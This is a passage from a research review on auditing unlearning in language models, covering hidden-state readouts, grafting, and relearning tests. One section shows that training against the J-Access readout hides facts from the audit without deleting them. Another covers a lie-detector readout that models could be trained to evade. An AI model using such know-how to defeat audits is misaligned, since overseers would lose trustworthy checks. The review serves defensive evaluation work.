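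The score worked as intended on models with a known history. A 1-billion-parameter Llama that had never seen half of the forget set scored 0.50. Lee and colleagues also compared 30 models that had trained on the forget set with 30 that hadn't. When they paired one model from each group, the untrained model scored higher in 97.1% of pairs, compared with 92.7% for a similar score based on the logit lens. A threshold of 0.77 separated the two groups best.

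### How deep the unlearning went

Lee and colleagues then scored 150 unlearned versions of the 1-billion-parameter model. The table shows one version per method, which they chose for its balance of forgetting, privacy and general usefulness, without looking at the depth score. The last column summarises four membership tests based on outputs, and a value of 1 means the result matches that of the retain-only model.

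| Method | Depth score | Membership tests |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| AltPO | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| SimNPO | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| "I don't know", preference training | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| RMU | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| NPO | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| "I don't know", ordinary training | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO exceed 0.77. Little of the facts' content could be recovered from the UNDIAL model's hidden states, but the membership tests still easily distinguished that model from the retain-only model. This supports the objection to treating a membership probe as a test for facts.

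SimNPO, NPO and gradient difference rank in the same order here as in the study by Goel and colleagues. RMU ranked first in that study but ranks below SimNPO here. The two studies used different model sizes and training settings, so either ranking might change with other sizes or settings.

Training a model to say "I don't know" can leave almost all of its knowledge in place. One model trained this way scored 0.08 overall, where a higher score means more knowledge was removed. It scored 0.62 on 21 yes-or-no questions, but below 0.05 on names, book titles and other details. Lee and colleagues suggest that the training changes deeper layers for yes-or-no questions because "I don't know" partly negates a "yes". For a name or a title, the reply is unrelated to the original answer, so the training mainly changes the output.

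The score also detects facts that the logit lens misses. In a model taught by preference training to say "I don't know", "historical fiction" was 80% erased according to the lens but only 21% erased according to patching. The lens detected no trace of the fact at layers 7 to 13, yet the original model's later layers could still recover most of it from those layers' states. Unlearning had apparently shifted the states so that the fixed unembedding no longer matched them.

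Without a retain-only model, developers can still measure the average fall caused by the unlearned model's states. This average ranked the 150 models almost exactly as the full score did (rank correlation 0.994). But it has no natural upper limit, so developers can use it to compare how much different methods erase, but not to judge whether any of them erases enough.

### Grafting a state into a model without the facts

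In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) inserted hidden states from the original model into a retain-only model, which had never learned the facts. They used Llama-3.1-8B and ten of the TOFU authors. Given a question and the beginning of the right answer, the retain-only model predicted the next token correctly 61% of the time, presumably because much of an answer consists of ordinary words or repeats the question. When the researchers replaced a single hidden state, at the final position and one layer, with the original model's state for the same text, the retain-only model predicted every token correctly.

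The retain-only model doesn't contain the missing facts in its later layers or in its own states at the author's name, so the information must have come from the one grafted vector. In causal tracing, by contrast, the receiving model already contains the fact, so its later layers may contribute some of the information.

Kim and colleagues divide recall into two stages. During formation, the original model puts the information that determines the next token into the hidden state. During readout, the remaining layers turn that state into a prediction. A model that never learned the facts can do the readout, so this stage relies on general abilities. Unlearning should therefore disrupt formation but not readout.

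The 100% figure makes the result look stronger than it is. After the last layer, only the unembedding remains, which should be nearly the same in two models fine-tuned from the same starting point, so a graft there is almost certain to work. How early the graft starts to work is more informative. Kim and colleagues define the boundary between formation and readout as the earliest layer at which the graft succeeds and after which it succeeds at every later layer. This boundary varied widely among the tokens that the retain-only model missed on its own, so no single layer is right for all facts.

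The grafted state also needn't contain the answer. If the question is about an author's country of birth and the state contains "Seoul", the retain-only model could supply "South Korea" from its general knowledge. So "formation" may end before the model has computed the answer.

### Unlearning at the boundary

TULIP is also the name of the unlearning method that Kim and colleagues built on this result. Instead of using a retain-only model to locate the boundary, TULIP estimates it with the logit lens, as the earliest layer from which the right token stays on top. At that layer, it trains the model to reduce

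cos²(h, u)

where h is the normalised hidden state, u is the right token's row in the unembedding, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The value is 0 when the two are perpendicular, so the lens then gives the token a score of 0. A second term keeps the hidden states for retained data close to their original values.

The logit lens located the boundary more accurately than the Jacobian lens or the tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer. Kim and colleagues suspect that those two lenses can show the answer before the model has finished forming it. That makes them less suitable for finding the boundary, but it could help an auditor detect early traces.

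In Llama-3.1-8B, TULIP reached a forget quality of 0.97, 0.89 and 0.72 for the three sizes of forget set, while the best other method reached 0.84, 0.54 and 0.16. TULIP also preserved the model's other answers at least as well. The model unlearned with TULIP tended to give the same wrong answers as the retain-only model. When prompted for the name of a geology author born in Karachi, both produced "Anaya Jehangir", while models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and RMU produced the forgotten name, Hina Ameen, or something close to it.

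TULIP wasn't always best. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama with the largest forget set, its forget quality was 0.16, compared with 0.37 for LUNAR, which steers hidden states towards refusal. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, TULIP cut the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr from 64.7% to 37.0%, still above the 25% expected from guessing. Zephyr's accuracy on a broad knowledge test also fell, from 58.9% to 52.8%.

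These tests evaluate the model by its answers. Auditing it with the logit lens would add little, because TULIP trains the model to defeat that lens. The facts could remain in a form the lens can't read, as in the "historical fiction" example. Compressing the weights to 4 bits lowered TULIP's forget quality from 0.89 to 0.30 but barely affected the retained answers. This rounding can't teach the model new facts, so some of the forgotten ones may have resurfaced. But forget quality can also fall because rounding changes the model's probabilities in other ways.

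### Stored values and access to them

A model may fail to state a fact because unlearning changed what it stores, or because unlearning changed how it uses what it stores. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. As in an associative memory, an MLP outputs a sum of value vectors, the rows of its final matrix, each weighted by a coefficient that depends on the text. The researchers used gradient difference and a preference method, DPO, to make Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B forget well-known subjects such as Harry Potter. They then restored the original value vectors, coefficients or attention outputs over five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured

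recovery = 1 − (difference from the original model's logits after restoring) / (difference before restoring)

Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect at any layer, with recovery below 0.001. Restoring the coefficients in the last two or three layers raised recovery to 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention outputs together raised it above 0.9. Restoring attention outputs while holding the coefficients at their values from after unlearning raised recovery to only about 0.08 in Llama and 0.2 in OLMo.

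Hong and colleagues conclude that these unlearning methods change how a model retrieves knowledge and leave the knowledge in the value vectors intact. The results are good evidence that changes to the value vectors didn't cause the forgetting. They don't fully show that the facts survived, because the restored coefficients came from the original model after it had recalled the answer, and could have carried that answer with them. In an associative memory, a fact also includes the link between a key and a value. If unlearning breaks the link between a name and its attributes, the fact is gone even if the attributes' value vectors are unchanged.

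The depth scores also suggest that unlearning doesn't always affect only the last layers. Gradient difference, one of the methods Hong and colleagues tested, scored 0.52 in the study by Lee and colleagues, about halfway between an intact fact and the retain-only level.

### Which traces are linear and which are used

Patil and colleagues found linear traces from which the logit lens recovered deleted answers. Goel and colleagues also found linear traces, but their probes recovered only membership in the forget set. Neither method shows that the unlearned model uses these traces. The reworded prompts give the best evidence that it does, because an edited model that states a deleted answer must still be able to recall it.

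Patching and grafting test whether later layers can use a state, even if its content isn't linearly encoded. At the layers where the lens didn't detect "historical fiction", later layers could still use the trace, but it couldn't be read through the unembedding. A linear map fitted to the unlearned model might have recovered it, but Lee and colleagues didn't test one.

In both experiments, however, another model's layers processed the state. Lee and colleagues passed the unlearned model's states to the original model, and Kim and colleagues passed the original model's states to the retain-only model. An auditor could combine the two designs by passing the unlearned model's states to the retain-only model. If the retain-only model then gave the forgotten answer, the fact would have to be in the unlearned model's state, since the retain-only model couldn't supply it.

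Even that would not show that the unlearned model can still output the fact. Someone who has only the unlearned model can't use the original model's later layers and would have to recover the fact another way, such as by rewording the question or training the model further.

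## Whether the traces predict that a fact will return

Unlearning can leave traces of a fact in a model's hidden states, but it is unclear how much they matter to a developer who releases the model. Researchers can test this by relearning, in which they briefly train the unlearned model on some of the forgotten items and check whether others return. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used such tests to see whether a readout of the hidden states predicts how much a model will recover. Models trained to do well on the readout recovered more rather than less.

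### The J-Access score

The readout is a score called J-Access. It is based on the Jacobian lens, which maps a hidden state to the output using averaged derivatives of the later layers. Song and colleagues preferred this lens to the logit lens because unlearning can shift hidden states so far that the unembedding no longer decodes them properly.

Each probe is a question that concerns one of the forgotten TOFU authors without naming that author. The target tokens are the pieces of the author's name. The researchers discard every probe for which the model outputs a target token, because ordinary tests already catch those cases. For each remaining probe, they record a hit if any target token is among the lens's top ten, at any position they read and in any layer of a band from the middle to the late layers. If A is the share of probes with a hit, then

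J-Access = (A of unlearned model − A of retain-only model) / (A of original model − A of retain-only model)

The researchers compute all three rates on the same probes. Suppose the unlearned model has hits on 40% of them, the retain-only model on 10% and the original on 50%. The score is (40 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 0.75, so unlearning has moved the model only a quarter of the way from the original level to the retain-only level. A model scores 0 if its hit rate matches the retain-only model's and 1 if it matches the original's, and scores can fall outside that range.

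The retain-only model gets some hits even though it never learned about the authors, because each probe gives the lens many chances to place part of a common name in its top ten. If this background rate is close to the original model's rate, the score becomes unstable. For example, with rates of 10% and 14%, a change of two percentage points in the unlearned model's hit rate would move its score by 0.5.

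The main version of J-Access detects whether a question about an author makes the author's name readable. It doesn't test for the details that someone might want deleted, such as a date of birth. A second, "knowledge-level" version expands the target tokens to include distinctive words from the answers. In both versions, the set of probes depends on the model. A model that still names authors in response to easy questions is scored on the harder ones, which makes comparisons between models less exact.

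### An audit of 398 unlearned models

The researchers applied the score to all 398 unlearned models from *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a project that collects unlearning methods and the measures for testing them. The forget set was the largest in TOFU and covered 20 authors.

| Method | Hit rate above retain-only model | Significantly above | Median J-Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
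| RMU | 83% | 67% | 0.88 |
| UNDIAL | 100% | 96% | 0.88 |
| AltPO | 85% | 67% | 0.75 |
| Gradient difference | 85% | 68% | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | 98% | 88% | 0.62 |
| "I don't know", preference training | 87% | 78% | 0.59 |
| NPO | 46% | 26% | 0.00 |
| All models | 85% | 73% | 0.69 |

The typical model had closed less than a third of the gap between the original and the retain-only model. Scores also varied widely within most methods, even among models with similar forget quality, so one model is not enough to judge a method.

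Several controls support the score. The signal disappeared for "twin" authors that the models had never seen, and it was stronger for the real targets than for matched decoys. Refitting the lens to the models after unlearning changed little, so a mismatch between the lens and the altered models doesn't explain the results. J-Access also had a rank correlation of −0.72 with the Unlearning Depth Score, which measures erasure by patching hidden states. The negative sign is expected, because a higher depth score means more complete erasure.

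The two measures still disagree about some methods. The UNDIAL model that Lee and colleagues selected had the deepest erasure in their comparison, at 0.87, but half of the UNDIAL models in the J-Access audit score 0.88 or higher, close to the original model. NPO shows the opposite pattern, with a depth score of only 0.62 and a median J-Access of zero. This may be partly because Lee and colleagues chose one well-balanced model per method, while the J-Access medians cover every training setting. Some settings may also have damaged the model overall, and a badly damaged model could have a J-Access score near zero without any targeted deletion.

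### Predicting recovery

For the relearning tests, Song and colleagues chose models that covered every method and a range of forget quality. They trained each model on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested it on the others. They counted an answer as revived if its overlap with the correct wording rose from below half of the original model's level to at least half.

Such training can also teach a model something new, as *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out. A model might learn how TOFU answers are usually phrased, and so produce more of the right words about an author it knows nothing about. To allow for this, Song and colleagues gave the retain-only model the same training and subtracted its revival rate from the unlearned model's. If 30% of answers revive in an unlearned model and 8% in the retain-only model, the excess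 revival is 22 percentage points. They also counted how many training steps a model needed for the average probability of the right answers to return to half its original level.

Models with higher J-Access recovered more and faster. J-Access had a rank correlation of 0.35 with excess revival and −0.70 with the number of steps. The correlation with revival was still 0.33 after controlling for forget quality and general usefulness, so J-Access provides information that these usual tests don't. The correlation averaged 0.45 within individual methods, so the score does more than identify weak methods. The knowledge-level version reached 0.71 in the same analysis, perhaps because it is based on some of the same words that the relearning test later scores.

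A correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the models' ranks. The correlation with speed is much stronger, but part of it could be because some models had forgotten less to begin with and so had less to recover.

A developer would be most likely to release a model that passes the behavioural tests. Among models that passed, with a forget quality above 0.01, the correlation between J-Access and revival was only 0.18. It would take about 120 models for a correlation that small to be significant at the 5% level, and Song and colleagues say only that the trend "remains positive". Some weakening is expected because these models probably differ less from one another. Even so, there is little evidence that J-Access can identify the riskier models among those that seem to have forgotten.

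### Why the score fails for single facts

Deletion requests often concern one person or one detail, so Song and colleagues also tested whether the readout could predict which answers would revive. They used AUROC, the probability that an answer that revives has a higher score than one that doesn't, where chance is 0.5. The version of J-Access they had fixed in advance had an AUROC of 0.504, compared with 0.555 for another version and 0.548 for the logit lens. The model's own probability for the right answer, which requires no access to hidden states, did slightly better at 0.582. Adding J-Access to the output-based measures improved the prediction by only 0.0002.

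A score can rank models correctly without predicting which facts will return in each model. Suppose one model has traces of 80 out of 100 facts and another has traces of 20. After relearning, 40 facts return in the first model and 10 in the second, so the model with more traces recovers more facts. But if 32 of the first model's 40 had a trace and 8 did not, its rate of return is 40% with or without a trace. If 2 of the second model's 10 had a trace and 8 did not, its rate is 10% either way.

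Song and colleagues propose that unlearning disables a retrieval pathway that many facts share, and that training on a few facts reopens it for the rest. If so, J-Access would measure how thoroughly the pathway is blocked, while the details of the new training would determine which facts return. This fits Hong and colleagues' conclusion that unlearning mainly changes how a model retrieves knowledge, but neither study traced such a pathway during relearning.

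Noise could produce the same pattern. One probe measures one fact only roughly, but averaging over many probes cancels most of the error. Chance may also partly determine whether a single answer revives, since none of the measures scored above 0.6. Repeating the relearning test with different training authors would help separate these explanations. If the same answers revived each time, the facts would have to differ in some lasting way that the readouts don't detect.

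### Training a model to pass the audit

Because models with less accessible names tend to recover less, a developer might want to include J-Access in the training objective. Song and colleagues tried this by penalising the model during unlearning whenever the lens could read the target tokens. They used two penalty strengths as well as no penalty, with three runs of each, and compared the results with models from other methods:

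| Model | J-Access | Unlearning Depth Score | Answers revived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.67 | 0.75 | 28.3% |
| Penalty of 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 34.7% |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 38.7% |
| Gradient difference, shallow erasure | 0.62 | 0.34 | 80.0% |
| Gradient difference, deep erasure | 0.09 | 0.97 | 2.5% |
| RMU, shallow erasure | 0.59 | 0.17 | 69.5% |
| RMU, deep erasure | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.0% |
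| "I don't know", preference training | 0.15 | 0.81 | 2.0% |

The penalty lowered J-Access but hardly changed the depth of erasure, and more answers came back. In the comparison models, which were not trained against the lens, low J-Access went with deep erasure and little recovery.

The penalty falls whenever the target tokens become harder to decode with the lens, whether the edit deletes the association or moves it to a direction that the lens decodes poorly. Patil and colleagues had seen a similar effect in GPT-J. After they edited the model to defeat the logit lens, reworded prompts still recovered many of the deleted answers.

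The experiment is stronger evidence that the penalty failed to delete the facts than that it made recovery worse. Each setting had only three runs, and the penalty also lowered the models' general usefulness from 0.53 to 0.47, so it may have affected recovery in some other way. The penalty removed less than a fifth of the original J-Access score, and a much stronger one might have different effects.

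Developers who train against a readout therefore need at least one test they did not use in training, such as patching or relearning. An outside auditor should ask which readouts the developer used. Picking the lowest-scoring of many finished models causes a milder version of the same problem, because some may score low for reasons unrelated to deletion.

### Testing for information in the weights

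A relearning test can also show, without any readout, that a model still contains information. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has fully removed the answer, the resulting weights should not depend on which year is correct. In symbols,

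I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ the weights before unlearning, U(θ) the weights afterward, and I the mutual information between U(θ) and Y.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so the researchers divide the forgotten facts into two sets, T and V, then train the unlearned model on T and test it on V. The facts have to be independent. For example, learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If the model gets the facts in V right after training on T, it must have had them already.

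Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers. They performed the unlearning with ordinary sentences, then retrained the model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. They define

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

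If these accuracies are 66% and 75%, the recovery rate is 88%. With four choices per question, guessing alone would give 25% accuracy, or a recovery rate of 33%, so a rate well above zero doesn't always mean knowledge has returned.

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. These facts included the years of historical events, answers to general exam questions, and hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. In one experiment, stronger unlearning with RMU reduced the model's accuracy to 25% on questions it should still have been able to answer, yet retraining brought back most of the years it had unlearned.

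The results differed for randomly generated birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate remained high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed nearly all the information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. TOFU models also learn their facts about authors through fine-tuning, so findings from TOFU, including those on J-Access, may not apply to facts learned in pretraining.

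The birthday result comes from a single dataset and was sensitive to a small mistake in it. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and retraining recovered the forgotten information. After a reviewer's question led the researchers to remove the duplicates, retraining no longer recovered most of that information for those two methods.

Retraining can reveal facts that are hidden quite selectively. Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the information had to remain in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays, compared with 82% on those the model was supposed to keep, and retraining on other unlearned birthdays raised it to 83%. The method could still miss facts if each one were hidden in a different part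 of the model, so failing to recover a fact by retraining doesn't prove that it was deleted.

The choice of training questions may also matter. Deeb and Roger restored forgotten business knowledge by training on unrelated fields such as chemistry. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that such recoveries come mainly from similar sentence structure, not similar topics. If so, an auditor who words the training questions very differently from the test questions might underestimate how much knowledge remains. Trying several formats would reduce that risk.

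### When there is no retain-only model

J-Access needs a retain-only model to set its zero point. Such a model exists for TOFU, but to get one for a fact learned in pretraining, the developer would have to repeat the pretraining without that fact.

*Position* recommends using the best available substitute and stating what it fails to approximate. The options include repeating only the affected stage of training, retraining a smaller model, or using a checkpoint from before the data appeared. None works well for a fact like Poland's capital, which occurs throughout the training text. A checkpoint from before the model saw it would lack almost everything else too. *Hubble* (2025) found that larger models memorise texts after fewer repetitions, so a smaller model is also an imperfect guide.

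Even a model retrained without the forget set may know the fact from other sources. If the forget set is a single article about Poland, the remaining text will still teach the model that Warsaw is the capital, and *Position* argues that a correctly unlearned model should then be able to say so. The original and retain-only models would then have nearly the same hit rate, and J-Access would divide by almost zero. An auditor who wants to know whether a private address is still extractable needs to compare against a model that doesn't know the address from any source.

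Questions whose answers the model never knew can provide such a comparison within the same model. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts a police technique in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto gives the model a multiple-choice question and reads the hidden state at the last token of each option. On questions the model answers correctly, the average difference between the hidden states of the right and wrong options gives a direction, much like an offset vector. For a new question, the model appears to recognise the option whose hidden state lies furthest along this direction.

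In eight models, this readout found the right option 70 to 87% of the time on questions the models knew but answered wrongly because they were instructed to. On questions they didn't know, it found the right option 28 to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After unlearning with RMU or NPO, its accuracy fell to about the level for unknown questions, including in existing unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

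However, when Deeb and Roger retrained a version of Zephyr-7B that had been through RMU, they recovered most of its lost accuracy on hazardous knowledge. A readout can therefore fall to the level expected for facts the model doesn't know while the information is still in the weights. Dingeto limits the claim to what prompts, passwords or triggers can bring out without further training, and warns that a model could be trained to evade the readout.

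An auditor could similarly set the zero point of J-Access by using invented people. Their names would have to be as common as those of the real people, because a familiar name is more likely to appear in the lens by chance. The auditor would still need the original model to set the upper end of the scale, and could also use it to rank several unlearned models by patching.

Comparing the model's weights before and after unlearning can at least expose methods that did very little. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measure how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, and how much unlearning changes that sensitivity, on material to forget, related material to keep, and general text. In Llama-3.1-8B, three of the 12 methods tested on hazardous knowledge changed the sensitivity by less than 1% on all three kinds of text. RMU changed it by about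 7% on the material to forget, 6% on the related material and 0.2% on general text, so it affected nearby knowledge almost as much as its target. Ataee and Triantafillou stress that a large change doesn't prove the knowledge was removed.

The test by Deeb and Roger doesn't need a retain-only model either, but it needs independent facts that underwent the same unlearning. A developer who has deleted hundreds of people's addresses could train on some and test the others, but a developer who has deleted only one address would have nothing to train on.

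Research on facts learned in pretraining can use a true reference, a model that never saw those facts, if someone funds a second pretraining run. *Hubble* provides pairs of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on the same text with and without inserted passages such as biographies and book extracts. Each passage appears a randomly chosen number of times, from zero to 256. In the largest model, none of three unlearning methods reduced memory of the targeted passages to the level of the reference model without also damaging memory of similar passages that should have been kept. Running J-Access and relearning tests on these pairs would show whether the results from TOFU hold for facts learned in pretraining.
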